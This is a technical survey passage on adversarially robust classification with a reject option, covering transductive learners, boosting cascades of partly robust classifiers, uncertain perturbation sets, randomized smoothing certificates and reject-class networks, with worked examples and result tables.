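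Rejection without transduction can defend an even larger budget, by results already covered, though it needs more data. An ordinary learner can use the full margin to find a classifier with low robust error at 2ε. Tramèr's construction with a rejection radius of 2ε then turns it into a selective classifier whose robust error with rejection at 4ε is no higher. For some classes, the ordinary learner must output a classifier outside H, but the construction works with any classifier. Because the rejection rule is added after learning, it doesn't affect the sample complexity, which depends on the VC dimension of H alone.

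| Learner | Budget at margin 2ε | Bound on training examples | Sure to find a classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transduction | ε | linear in VC | yes |
| Transduction and rejection | 3ε | linear in VC | no |
| Robust classifier first, then rejection | 4ε | exponential in VC | yes |

For data with a margin of 8/255, the three budgets are 4/255, 12/255 and 16/255. The combination's advantage over learning a robust classifier first is therefore that it requires fewer examples, and this advantage depends on the learner finding a solution.

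### What the learner can find

Step 2 of the proof used the point q, but the learner receives only z. Since q could be anywhere within 2ε/3 of z, the learner of Palumbo and colleagues requires a classifier that is constant on the ball of radius ε/3 around every point in that region. These balls overlap, so this is the same as requiring a constant label within ε of z.

That demand is much stronger than condition 3 can support. On the line, where the margin is 1, condition 3 allows budgets up to 1.5. At a budget of 0.75, the training points allow any threshold between −0.75 and 0.75. If the adversary moves one test input from −1 to −0.25 and another from +1 to 0.25, the learner needs a constant label from −1 to 0.5 and from −0.5 to 1. No threshold in the allowed range satisfies both, so two perturbed inputs are enough to make the solution set empty. At a budget above 1, the solution set is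 empty even if the adversary does nothing, because the label must stay constant from each clean point past the middle, and no threshold can do that for both points.

Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2024) state the limitation in *Two Heads are Actually Better than One*, the later, retitled version of the paper. Their table now separates soundness (any solution found is good) from completeness (the learner does find one). Soundness needs OPT(U^{2/3}) = 0 and completeness needs OPT(U²) = 0. They therefore guarantee a solution once the data margin is twice the budget, which is the condition for transduction alone.

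Rejection also has no effect on the solutions the original learner finds. If h is constant within ε of z, it is also constant within ε/3, so the selective classifier accepts every input in the batch. The ball of radius ε around z also contains the clean input x, so h(z) = h(x), and the counting argument bounds the error without using rejection or any condition on OPT. Palumbo and colleagues come close to this in a lemma of the 2023 version, which shows that in the realizable case their solution set equals that of the transductive learner at the full budget. Transduction alone therefore also guarantees that if the learner finds a solution, the solution is good. The figure of three comes from comparing a conditional guarantee with an unconditional one.

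We can also work out how much rejection would add if the learner knew the intermediate points. The learner could take the midpoint between x and z and require h to have a constant label within ε/2 of it. That ball contains both x and z, so h labels z correctly whenever it labels x correctly, without rejecting anything. The data margin only has to equal the budget. Knowing the intermediate points therefore gives a factor of 2 improvement over ordinary transduction, and rejection contributes the remaining factor of 1.5.

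The 2024 version adds one case in which rejection does help. The learner collects every classifier in H that would be acceptable for at least one possible choice of intermediate points. By condition 3, the collection includes a classifier that suits the true intermediate points. If it contains only one classifier, that one must be right, and the learner can use it even though it isn't constant within ε of the test inputs. Palumbo and colleagues report an example where this learner meets the bound while transduction alone has an error of at least 1/2, however large the sample.

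The simplest example of this kind is a class that contains only the threshold at 0. At a budget of 1.4, condition 3 holds because 2 × 1.4/3 ≈ 0.93 is below the margin of 1. The learner uses its only classifier and rejects every input within 1.4/3 ≈ 0.47 of the threshold. The adversary can move an input at −1 no further than the point 0.4, which is inside the rejection zone. A learner that cannot reject has an expected error of at least 1/2, since the adversary can move every test input to 0.

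But if we add a second threshold at 0.001 to the class, the collection contains two classifiers and the extra case no longer applies. Neither threshold is constant within 1.4 of the test inputs, so the solution set is empty, even though either threshold would have been a good choice. Most practical classes contain many nearly identical classifiers, such as a network and the same network with one weight slightly changed, so the extra case should be rare.

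The threefold gain therefore applies only narrowly. In general, a learner of this kind is certain to succeed only at the budgets that transduction alone covers. The theorem also doesn't specify what the learner should do when the solution set is empty. If the learner then rejects the whole batch, every unperturbed input in it counts as an error. Palumbo and colleagues suggest that a robust classifier should be easier to find near the clean data than near fully perturbed inputs, but leave the conditions for this to future work. They use the theorem mainly to motivate a practical training method, which doesn't have to meet the all-or-nothing requirement and whose performance has to be shown in experiments.

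### When no classifier in the class is perfect

In the agnostic case, the transductive learner picks the classifier that minimises the larger of two shares, instead of requiring both to be zero. The first is the share of training inputs for which the classifier's label is wrong somewhere in U⁻¹, and the second is the share of test inputs around which its label changes.

The factor of 2 in the bound 2·OPT(U²) comes from adding two kinds of failure. A perturbed test input can get a wrong label because h is wrong about the clean input or because h labels the clean and perturbed inputs differently. With enough examples, h's error on clean test inputs is close to its error on clean training inputs, and each kind of failure affects at most about OPT(U²) of the test inputs. In the worst case, the two kinds affect different inputs.

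This factor of two matters on real data. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 that Palumbo and colleagues cite for a budget of 8/255 is 71.1 per cent. If OPT at that radius were the corresponding error, 0.289, the transductive bound at 4/255 could not fall below an error of 57.8 per cent, however many examples the learner had. The bound for transduction with rejection would have the same floor at 12/255. The bound for learning a robust classifier first and then adding rejection would have a floor of 28.9 per cent at 16/255, because neither step doubles the error.

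The agnostic bound of Palumbo and colleagues also leaves open whether the learner finds a solution. The learner's classifier has to be the best choice for every possible set of intermediate points at once, but the best choice for one set may not be best for another. Transduction alone avoids this problem because it minimises a single quantity, a share of n inputs. This share can take only finitely many values, so some classifier always attains the minimum.

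With arbitrary test inputs, even a small clean error weakens the guarantee substantially. If OPT(I) is 0.01, the term 2√(2·OPT(I)) alone adds 28 percentage points to the bound. Better analysis could not remove the square root, because Goldwasser and colleagues prove that when some function in H has an error of at most η on both the training and the test distribution, no learner can guarantee a total of errors and rejections below order √η.

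## When the margin holds for only part of the data

The guarantees so far require a large enough margin at nearly every clean input, but trained networks often have one at only some inputs. The best robust accuracy on ImageNet that Blum and colleagues cite, for example, is about 38 per cent. They show that a chain of such partly robust classifiers can withstand perturbations of size ε on nearly all inputs, provided that training keeps producing classifiers that each have a constant label within 2ε of, say, 30 per cent of the inputs their predecessors failed on. Individual classifiers in the chain may reject, but the chain as a whole always gives a label.

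### Barely robust learners

The method needs a learner that works on more than one distribution of clean inputs. Blum and colleagues consider every distribution for which some function labels all clean inputs and all their perturbations correctly. Blum and colleagues argue that image data meet this condition, citing the distances between classes that Yang and colleagues measured. A learner is barely robust if, on any such distribution, it outputs with probability at least 1 − γ a classifier h with two properties:

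- For at least a share β of clean inputs x, h is constant on U⁻¹(U)(x).
- h mislabels at most a share η of clean inputs.

If U(x) is the norm ball of radius ε around x, then U⁻¹(U)(x) is the ball of radius 2ε, so β is the share of clean inputs whose label is constant within distance 2ε.

A classifier can have a margin of 2ε at some inputs even when the classes are less than 4ε apart. With the clean points −1 and +1 again and a budget of 0.9, no classifier can label both points correctly and be constant within 1.8 of each. But a classifier that labels everything from −0.8 upward positive and everything below negative is constant within 1.8 of +1 and still labels −1 correctly. It meets the definition with β = 1/2 and η = 0.

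### The cascade, round by round

Blum and colleagues turn each classifier h into the selective classifier G described earlier, which labels z only if h is constant on all of U⁻¹(z). For a norm ball, the rejection radius is ε. If G labels a perturbation of x, the label is therefore h(x). G never rejects a perturbation of x if h is constant on U⁻¹(U)(x), because that set contains every input G checks for those perturbations.

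The algorithm, β-RoBoost, trains a sequence of classifiers:

1. Train h₁ on examples from the full distribution.
2. Draw new examples and keep only those where h₁ changes its label within 2ε. Train h₂ on them.
3. In each later round, keep only examples where every earlier classifier changes its label within 2ε, and train the next classifier on those.

At prediction time, the cascade passes the received input to G₁, then to G₂ if G₁ rejects it, and so on, and outputs the first label returned. If all T selective classifiers reject the input, the cascade can output any label, and the analysis counts this as an error.

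On the line, h₁ can be the classifier that changes its label at −0.8. It covers +1, so only −1 is left for the second round, where h₂ can label everything negative. With a budget of 0.9, the adversary can move +1 no further left than 0.1. Every input within 0.9 of 0.1 is at −0.8 or above, so G₁ outputs "positive". If the adversary moves −1 to −0.1, both labels occur within 0.9, so G₁ rejects and G₂ outputs "negative". The cascade classifies both points correctly under every perturbation within the budget.

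For the error bound, call a clean input covered once some classifier is constant within 2ε of it. Each round covers at least a share β of the inputs that reach it, so at most (1 − β)^(t−1) of all clean inputs reach round t. A covered input gets a wrong label only if a classifier whose round it reached mislabels the clean input, and round t adds at most η·(1 − β)^(t−1) to the error in this way. Summing over the rounds and adding the inputs that no classifier covers gives

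robust error ≤ η/β + (1 − β)^T.

Blum and colleagues bring this below a target τ by setting T = ln(2/τ)/β and η = βτ/2, which keeps each term at or below τ/2.

Suppose 30 per cent of the remaining inputs are covered in each round and the target is 5 per cent. The formula gives 12.3, so 13 rounds, and allows a clean error of 0.75 per cent per round. Using the bound directly shows that 11 rounds are enough:

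| Rounds | Inputs not yet covered, at most | Robust error, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.8% |
| 2 | 49.0% | 50.3% |
| 3 | 34.3% | 35.9% |
| 5 | 16.8% | 18.9% |
| 8 | 5.8% | 8.1% |
| 11 | 2.0% | 4.4% |
| 13 | 1.0% | 3.4% |

The later rounds need a lot of data. By round 11, only about 1 example in 35 is still uncovered. If every round trains on the same number of examples, the 11 rounds together require about 116 times that number of draws. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the last round would have about 1,400 left to train on.

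Most of these draws do not need a human label. In a variant for unlabelled data, the learner trains one classifier on a labelled sample and uses it to label everything else. The learner then has to tolerate this classifier's few wrong labels.

The limit on clean error is also strict, since it shrinks with the target robust error. Blum and colleagues relax it by using the cascade only to reach a robust error of 1/3, which takes 6 rounds at β = 0.3 and allows a clean error of 5 per cent. They then repeat the procedure on reweighted examples and take a majority vote of the resulting cascades, which lowers the robust error to any target.

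### Whether the label must be constant within 2ε

The final guarantee, which is for a budget of ε, already implies the requirement of a constant label within 2ε. Blum and colleagues prove that any learner able to reach a low robust error at ε can be converted into a barely robust one at 2ε.

The conversion starts from a classifier that is robust at ε on all but a share τ of inputs. It labels everything within 2ε of the robust positive inputs positive, and everything else negative. No robust negative input can fall in the positive region, because it would share a perturbed input with a robust positive one, and the original classifier would have to give that perturbed input both labels. The new classifier is constant within 2ε of the robust positive inputs, and its clean error is at most 2τ. Applying this to the more common label gives β = (1 − τ)/2. With ten classes, the same construction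 guarantees only (1 − τ)/10, or about one class per round.

When β is above 1/2, a constant label on U(x) alone is enough, and ordinary boosting works. Each round puts more weight on the examples where earlier classifiers were not robust. This continues until, for every training example, more than half of the classifiers are right on all of U(x), so their majority vote is too. *A Multiclass Boosting Framework for Achieving Fast and Provable Adversarial Robustness* (2021) develops this approach for many classes. In the version that Blum and colleagues use, with a robust error of at most 1/3 per round, 50,000 training examples require about 520 rounds.

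Blum and colleagues show with a counterexample that a constant label on U(x) is no longer enough at β = 1/2. Their example has an infinite row of columns, each with a top, a middle and a bottom input. Tops are positive, bottoms are negative, and the adversary can move either to the middle of its column. The class contains every possible labelling of the middles, and in each column only the end whose label matches the middle's occurs as a clean input.

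A learner that labels each middle by tossing a coin makes no clean errors and is robust on half of the inputs on average. No learner can guarantee a robust error below 1/2, because it can learn the right middle label only for columns in its training sample, and the distribution can spread over far more columns than any sample covers. The larger set U⁻¹(U) rules this case out, because for a top input it includes the bottom of the same column, and no classifier in the class gives both the same label.

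The same problem is trivial with a reject option. A selective classifier that labels tops positive, labels bottoms negative and rejects every middle needs no training data and has zero robust error with rejection.

### Less budget in exchange for no rejections

Elsewhere, rejection increases the budget at the price of rejected inputs. The cascade works in the other direction, giving up part of the radius so that it can always answer. The rule for margins and rejection radii makes the comparison exact, apart from ties:

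| Classifier | Where it has margin 2ε | Rejection radius | Correct up to | Correct or rejected up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reject option | every input | none | 2ε | 2ε |
| Tramèr's construction | every input | 2ε | 0 (clean input only) | 4ε |
| One stage of the cascade | the inputs it covers | ε | ε | 3ε |
| Whole cascade | a share β of the rest in each round | ε in each stage | ε, on nearly all inputs | does not reject |

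h₁ alone would withstand 2ε on the 30 per cent of the data that it covers. But it is impossible to tell from the received input alone whether it came from that 30 per cent. Each stage uses half of its radius to check this, which leaves ε for the adversary. The cascade also stays within the limit for classifiers that always answer, which is half the distance between classes. On the line, it works for any budget below 1.

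The cascade can also stop early and reject any input that no stage labels. After three rounds in the example, at most 1.6 per cent of clean inputs can be perturbed so that the cascade accepts a wrong label. A clean input is then rejected only if all three classifiers change their label within ε of it, which happens for at most 34.3 per cent of clean inputs. The share may be much lower, because an uncovered input is only guaranteed to have a label change within 2ε, not within ε.

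### Whether real learners keep making progress

The bound assumes that the learner covers the same share β in every round, although each later round contains only the difficult inputs that earlier classifiers did not cover. A network that is robust on 30 per cent of all images may be robust on them because they are easy. If the next two rounds covered only 10 and then 3 per cent of the remaining images, 61 per cent of all images would still be uncovered after three rounds. Blum and colleagues leave open whether adversarial training satisfies this assumption.

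Montasser tested the cascade on linear support vector machines, for which the margin is the distance to a flat boundary. The task was to tell odd from even MNIST digits. Two rounds raised robust accuracy from 73.9 to 80.05 per cent at an ℓ₂ budget of 0.5, and from 48.1 to 70.12 per cent at a budget of 1.0. The second result is more interesting because the single classifier was robust on less than half of the images at that budget. But linear classifiers are simple and easy to check exactly, so the gains may not carry over to deep networks.

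If later rounds cannot reach the full radius ε, Blum and colleagues suggest halving the radius each round. The first classifier then protects its share of the inputs at ε, the second at ε/2, the third at ε/4, and so on. The inputs no longer share a single budget, which may be acceptable if the difficult ones lie closer to other classes anyway.

Every stage also has to verify that a label is constant over a ball, both to select training examples and to answer. If an incomplete search misses a change of label at prediction time, an early stage may give a wrong answer to an input that a later stage would have labelled correctly. If a stage instead fails to prove that a label is constant when it is, the harm is smaller because the input moves on to the next stage.

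### When the perturbation set is uncertain

The cascade uses U in every round, so the learner has to know it. Lechner, Pathak and Urner (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets*, instead give the learner a collection of candidate perturbation sets that includes the adversary's true one. They use robust error with rejection to evaluate classifiers that may reject inputs.

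If the candidate perturbation sets are nested, such as ℓ∞ balls of unknown radius, the learner may not need to reject. If some classifier in the class has zero robust error for the true set, the learner can train against the largest candidate for which some classifier still has zero robust error on the training examples. This candidate contains the true set, so a classifier robust to it is also robust to the true set. Lechner and colleagues prove that a finite VC dimension is enough in this case.

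Without a perfect classifier, a learner can fail even with only two candidate perturbation sets, one nested inside the other. In an example from Lechner and colleagues, a positive input makes up 1/4 of the data and a negative input 3/4, with a third input between them. Either only the positive input can be moved to the middle, or both can. If only the positive input can, the middle should be labelled positive, which gives a robust error of 0. If both can, it should be labelled negative, which gives an error of 1/4. The training data look the same in both cases, so the learner can't tell which label is right, and the wrong one adds 1/4 to the error in the first case and 1/2 in the second. Rejecting the middle input gives zero robust error with rejection in both cases.

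Rejection can be necessary even when a perfect classifier exists. Let −3 be positive and +3 negative, let the class consist of all thresholds with positive labels on the left, and let the adversary move inputs on the left by up to a and inputs on the right by up to b. If a + b is just under 6, the two ranges almost meet, and only a threshold in the gap between them is robust. The gap could be anywhere between −3 and +3, and the training data don't show where. Lechner and colleagues also let the learner query an attack oracle, which either confirms that a classifier is robust at a given input or returns a perturbation that changes the predicted label. Each answer can help locate the gap, but the gap can be arbitrarily small, so no fixed number of queries is enough.

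With a reject option, the learner needs no queries. It trains one classifier as if only left inputs could move, and another as if only right inputs could. The first classifier's threshold is close to +3, and the second's is close to −3. The learner accepts an input only where both classifiers give the same label, so it rejects nearly everything between the two clean points. This is a valid solution under robust error with rejection, but it has the same weakness as the classifier that accepts only the exact clean points.

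The same method works for several families of nested sets, such as ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ balls whose radii are all unknown. The learner trains one classifier per family and answers only when they all agree. One of them is robust to the true perturbations, so the learner accepts a wrong label only if that classifier fails. If each classifier has a robust error of at most 1 per cent for its own family, all three agree on the correct label for at least 97 per cent of clean inputs, and the robust error with rejection is at most 3 per cent.

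For some classes, the learner needs no candidates. It can accept only the inputs to which every classifier that fits the training data gives the same label. If one of those classifiers is robust to the true perturbations, the selective classifier never accepts a wrong label, whatever the perturbation set is. It may reject clean inputs, and Lechner and colleagues bound the share it rejects with the disagreement coefficient. This coefficient compares the share of inputs on which nearly optimal classifiers disagree to the distance of those classifiers from the best one. For thresholds it is at most 2, because classifiers that differ from the best threshold on a share r of inputs can disagree only on a share r on each side of it.

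For intervals, the coefficient has no upper limit. If all training inputs are negative, the learner has to reject every gap between them. Goldwasser and colleagues' learner avoids this only because it is given the test inputs.

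## Certifying a budget with rejection

Searching near a received input for one with a different label is intractable, so a selective classifier can use a certifier instead. The certifier attempts to prove that no such input exists, and the classifier accepts the received input only if the proof succeeds.

### From two certificates to a budget

Let h be a classifier with a sound certifier, so that if the certifier certifies an input at radius r, h gives the same label to every point within distance r of that input. The selective classifier returns h(z) if the certifier certifies z at radius r, and rejects z otherwise. Suppose that h labels a clean input x correctly and that x is certified at a radius R ≥ r. Then, in any norm, the selective classifier accepts x and either rejects or correctly labels every input within distance R + r of x.

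This is the m + r rule with R in place of the margin, so with r = R the budget is 2R.

The two certificates can come from different methods. A developer computes R in advance on labelled test images and can spend hours on it, but the certifier with radius r has to run on every input the system receives, so it needs to be fast. If the methods differ, the developer also has to check that the faster one certifies x at radius r.

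*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes the usual way of using a certificate, which is to certify the received input at the adversary's budget and abstain if that fails. This leaves out R and amounts to a rejection radius of r = ε, which prevents wrong labels from being accepted without requiring a margin. If the adversary inserts words into a text, the certifier has to check the inverse set, which means covering deletions.

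### Why an incomplete certifier is still safe

Practical certifiers are incomplete, so they sometimes fail to certify inputs whose label is constant over the perturbation set. Such a failure can only add a rejection, because the classifier accepts only certified inputs. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope (2017)* uses a certifier as a detector. The detector flags every adversarial example in the test set, but it also flags some clean images.

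Suppose the threshold on the line is at 0, the clean points are at −1 and +1, and the certifier can prove only half of an input's true distance to the threshold. At r = 0.5, it succeeds only on inputs at least 1 away from 0, which just includes the clean points. The guaranteed budget is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, but the classifier withstands any perturbation smaller than 2 because the additional rejections have the same effect as a larger rejection radius. At r = 0.75, the classifier rejects everything closer to 0 than 1.5, including both clean points.

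### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works with any base classifier f, because it only needs f's answers on noisy copies of the input. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every coordinate. If the most likely label has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, g's label is constant within an ℓ₂ distance of

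R = (σ/2)·[Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)],

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Since p_B is at most 1 − p_A, the simpler radius R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A) is also valid whenever p_A is above 1/2.

The formula comes from a worst case over all possible base classifiers. Suppose we know only that f gives a label with probability p around x. Among all classifiers with this property, the one whose probability falls fastest as x moves has a flat boundary at right angles to the movement. After a move of length s, the probability is still at least

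Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ).

This is at least 1/2 as long as s is at most σ·Φ⁻¹(p). The bound does not depend on the network's architecture, which is why smoothing scales to large models.

For σ = 0.25 and a lower bound of 0.9 on p_A, Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and R ≈ 0.32. A selective classifier with r = 0.3 accepts an input if its top label has a probability of at least Φ(0.3/0.25) ≈ 0.885. It accepts the clean input, and the budget is 0.32 + 0.3 = 0.62. On a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ₂ budget of 0.62 covers ℓ∞ perturbations of up to about 2.9/255.

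By the same worst-case bound, a perturbation of size s reduces the certified radius by at most s. Ignoring sampling error, g is therefore guaranteed to answer correctly for perturbations of size up to R − r = 0.02, but beyond that it may reject the input.

Zargarbashi and colleagues give certified accuracies at several radii for smoothed networks with σ = 0.5, which show what a reject option adds. A correctly classified image with a certified radius of 0.25 counts towards a budget of 0.25 without rejection, but towards 0.5 with rejection if r is also 0.25. The last three columns below are percentages of test images, and the ones with rejection are derived from the R + r rule.

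| Dataset and network | ℓ₂ budget | Certified without rejection | Certified with rejection | Clean images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 0.5 | 40.7 | 53.0 | 38.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 0.75 | 29.6 | 46.7 | 47.8 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.5 | 47.6 | 53.6 | 35.1 |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 0.5 | 51.6 | 55.2 | 21.0 |

The gain is largest where certified accuracy falls steeply with the radius. The share of rejected clean images is high in every row, though the network would have mislabeled many of them anyway. The CIFAR-10 network dates from 2019, so newer networks might reach much better absolute figures.

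### Failure probability, sampling cost and abstention

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a deep network, so the procedure estimates it by sampling. Zargarbashi and colleagues use 2,000 noisy copies of each image for the ResNets. The first 50 determine the label, and the other 1,950 give a lower confidence bound on its probability. Using the same copies for both would bias the estimate towards whichever label happened to come up most often.

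The user chooses α, and the bound exceeds the true probability with a chance of at most α. If the clean certificate is valid, the selective classifier can accept a wrong label within the budget only when the bound is too high. The guarantee applies to each query separately, so an adversary who can try Q different inputs succeeds at least once with probability at most Qα. At α = 0.001, this limit reaches 1 after a thousand attempts and no longer guarantees anything.

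Lowering α from 0.001 to 10⁻⁸ raises the share of votes needed for acceptance only from about 92 to about 94 per cent in the example above (σ = 0.25, r = 0.3) with 1,000 copies. The chance of at least one success in a million attempts is then at most 1 per cent. Certificates for clean test images can also be too large. At α = 0.001, this will happen for up to ten of 10,000 images on average.

The number of copies has a larger effect. Even if all n copies receive the same label, the lower bound on its probability is only α^(1/n), which limits the radius. For σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001:

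| Noisy copies | Votes needed to accept at r = 0.3 | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98% | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 91.6% | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 89.5% | 0.80 |

If the classifier uses fewer copies, it rejects more inputs, but the chance of an unsound certificate stays at α. *Robust Privacy* reports a related effect in its experiments. Taking more samples at the same noise level improved both accuracy and the protected range, but each query took more computation.

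Smoothing also has an "abstain" answer, which protects against sampling error rather than an adversary. A smoothed classifier abstains if the votes do not establish that any label has a probability above 1/2. This is the acceptance rule with r = 0. If an input's top label has a true probability of 0.51, the classifier will usually abstain with 1,000 copies but answer with 100,000. If the true probability is 0.7, 1,000 copies are enough to establish the label, but the radius is only about 0.13, so a selective classifier with r = 0.3 should reject the input however many copies it draws.

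An adversary who pushes an image deep into the region of a wrong label causes no abstention. Abstention is also common without an adversary. The CIFAR-10 network in the table had no established majority for 19 per cent of the test images. Both these misclassifications and these abstentions add to the robust error with rejection.

### Networks with a reject class

Running a certifier on every received input takes a lot of computation. Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*, instead train a network that has "reject" as an additional output class. In deployment, each input needs only one ordinary pass through the network. The certifier runs only before deployment, on labelled test images, and tries to prove that the network outputs either the correct label or "reject" everywhere within ε of each image. This gives the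 share of test images that can be certified, but no proof for any particular answer in deployment.

The proof relies on interval bound propagation (IBP), which tracks a range for every unit in the network. At the input, an ℓ∞ ball gives each coordinate a centre c and a half-width u = ε. A layer with weights W and offsets b turns these into

c′ = Wc + b and u′ = |W|u,

with |W| containing the absolute values of the weights. ReLU is then applied to both ends of each range. The ranges always contain the true values, but they ignore how units depend on each other. For inputs between 0 and 1, suppose one unit outputs x + 1, another outputs x, and the next layer subtracts the second from the first. The true difference is always 1, while the interval calculation gives a range from 0 to 2. Such slack builds up from layer to layer and makes the certifier incomplete.

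With a reject class a, the certifier has to show for every wrong label k that the score of y or the score of a is at least the score of k, at every point of the ball. It need not be the same one everywhere. Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, write the condition as

min over the ball of max{s_y − s_k, s_a − s_k} ≥ 0.

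To check this condition, the certifier takes a weighted average of the two differences. The average can't exceed the larger difference, so the condition holds if, for some choice of weights, the average's minimum over the intervals is at least 0. Suppose a hidden unit t ranges from −1 to 1, with s_y − s_k = 0.2 + t and s_a − s_k = 0.2 − t. Each difference can fall to −0.8, so neither the correct label nor rejection beats k for every t. But with equal weights the differences always average 0.2, so at least one of the correct label and rejection beats k at every t.

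The training loss has three parts:

- The ordinary robust loss rewards the correct label on the worst perturbation and gives no credit for rejecting it.
- The robust loss with rejection takes the smaller of the loss for y and the loss for "reject", so either answer will do.
- The clean loss rewards the correct label on unperturbed images.

Training minimises upper bounds on the first two losses, computed from the intervals. For the second, Baharlouei and colleagues leave the reject classes out of the denominator of the bound, so a high reject score does not raise it. Only the clean loss and the ordinary robust loss discourage the network from rejecting everything.

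### Several reject classes

All scores are linear in the outputs of the last hidden layer, so the region where a single reject class beats label k has one flat boundary. Several reject classes cover a union of such regions and can reject perturbations in different directions. An additional layer could merge them into a single class, but the intervals would be looser. In a 400-point example by Baharlouei and colleagues, a two-layer network with two reject classes had 14 points verified through rejection and 13 unverified. For a three-layer network with one reject class, the counts were 8 and 21.

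On CIFAR-10, shallow networks improved with up to four reject classes but did worse with ten than with one, because most of the classes captured the same perturbations or none. Baharlouei and colleagues call this model degeneracy. They counter it by adding a penalty when a reject class's average weight in the verification condition is too small. With this penalty, performance stays nearly the same from four classes to twenty.

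A tighter certifier also helps. β-CROWN splits the problem into cases according to whether each uncertain ReLU unit is on or off, which can require 2^N cases for N such units. It certified 1 to 2 per cent more than IBP on the same shallow networks, but it is too slow to use during training.

A clean image can pass verification even when the network rejects it, as happens at t = −0.5 in the example with the hidden unit t. Robust error with rejection counts such an image as an error, so the two measures are not directly comparable. Baharlouei and colleagues report a verified error of 64.57 per cent on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, below their clean error of 66.25 per cent. A clean image accepted with a wrong label can never pass verification, so at least 1.68 per cent of the images must be rejected when clean and still pass. Their robust error with rejection is therefore at least 66.25 per cent.

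### Certified classification and certified rejection compared

In 2022, Tramèr compared certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 with and without rejection. The best certified classifier he considered reached 39 per cent at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, while the network with rejection by Sheikholeslami and colleagues reached 37 per cent at 8/255. With the budgets doubled to 8/255 and 16/255, the accuracies were 33 per cent without rejection and 32 per cent with it. Tramèr took the close match as support for his factor of two between the budgets.

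The match is weak evidence because it rests on only two pairs of figures, from networks trained in different ways, and the figures for rejection may include rejected clean images. Tramèr also notes that the comparison means less for certified defences, because slow computation can plausibly improve certification. With unlimited time, one could certify any robust classifier by checking every point in the ball. A reject-class network that clearly beat certified classifiers at half the budget would therefore not be suspicious in the way an untested detector would be.

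In the other direction, the R + r rule gives a firm baseline for reject-class networks. Tramèr describes the 39 per cent classifier as implying an inefficient detector at 8/255. But if the classifier's certifier is fast enough to run on every received image, accepting only images certified at 4/255 achieves the same 39 per cent. A reject-class network must exceed 39 per cent to offer more than a saving in computation.

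More recent classifiers raise the baseline. The ℓ∞-trained network from Jiang and colleagues' 2024 comparison had a certified accuracy of 36.3 per cent at 8/255. With a rejection radius of 8/255, it would be certified for 36.3 per cent of images at 16/255:

| Approach on CIFAR-10 | Certified at 8/255 | Certified at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier in Tramèr's comparison, with a certifier as rejection rule | 39% | 33% |
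| Jiang and colleagues' classifier, with a certifier as rejection rule | at least 36.3% | 36.3% |
| Sheikholeslami and colleagues, one reject class | 37% | 32% |
| Baharlouei and colleagues, several reject classes | – | 35.4%, including rejected clean images |

At 16/255, an ordinary certified classifier from 2024 with a rejection rule does slightly better than either kind of reject-class network, and its figure includes no rejected clean images. The comparison ignores running time, and the certifier behind the 36.3 per cent may be too slow for routine use.

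Zargarbashi and colleagues list a certified accuracy on ImageNet of 41.2 per cent at an ℓ₂ radius of 36/255 for LipNeXt, a 2026 network with two billion parameters, and 35.0 per cent for a 2023 predecessor. With rejection, the same 41.2 per cent would hold at 72/255, or about 0.28. Networks of this type limit how fast their scores can change with the input, so a certificate can be computed from a single pass. This makes them well suited to certifying received inputs.

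### The logit margin as a substitute for distance

If the difference between any two logits can change by at most L per unit of distance, then a logit margin of M guarantees that no perturbation smaller than M/L changes the top class. Ordinary networks have no useful limit L, so a threshold on their logit margin doesn't certify any radius.

Ngnawé and colleagues (2024) rely on a weaker property they call margin consistency, meaning that inputs with larger logit margins also have larger input margins. If the two rankings agreed perfectly, some threshold on the logit margin would pick out exactly the inputs whose input margin exceeds r. But the rank correlations they measured on test images reached at most 0.86. A rejection rule also has to work on perturbed inputs, and an adversary can choose ones with large logit margins.

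Rejecting inputs by logit margin can fail to stop an attack. Suppose a classifier on the line has a score difference of 10x to the right of 0 and x to the left, and rejects inputs with a logit margin below 0.75. It then rejects inputs between −0.75 and 0.075. An adversary with a budget of 1.5 can move −1 to 0.5, where the logit margin is 5 and the classifier accepts the wrong label. Dividing the logit margin by L = 10 restores the proof, but gives −1 a certified radius of only 0.1, although its true margin is 1. A certifier with r = 0.75 would therefore reject −1.

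### Proxy certificates

Zargarbashi and colleagues keep a formal guarantee but weaken what it covers. Their proxy certificate, ProxC, replaces the 1,950 passes for the certificate with one. The network scores a single noisy copy of the input, and the system accepts the label if the score is above a threshold λ. To choose λ:

1. Collect a few hundred unlabelled clean images and run the full smoothing certificate on each at radius r.
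2. Add noise once to each image and record the network's score.
3. Pick the lowest λ at which only a small share of the images are above the threshold without having a certificate.

The target is a false-approval rate of at most α, usually 5 per cent. This is the share of all inputs that the proxy approves although a perturbation of size up to r has changed their label. An adversary can also use the perturbation to raise the chance of approval, so the calibration has to meet a stricter level on clean images:

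α_r = Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ).

With α = 5 per cent, σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, this is 1.6 per cent. At r = 0.5 it falls to 0.41 per cent. That requires at least 244 calibration images, because the proxy approves nothing with fewer.

On ImageNet with a ResNet-50 and r = 0.14, the full certificate and the two ways of using the proxy compare as follows:

| Method | Images approved | Approved and correct | Passes per image |
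|---|---|---|---|
| Full smoothing certificate | 70.1% | 56.1% | 2,000 |
| Proxy alone | 56.1% | 48.5% | 51 |
| Proxy, then full certificate if it rejects | 72.4% | not given here | 829 |

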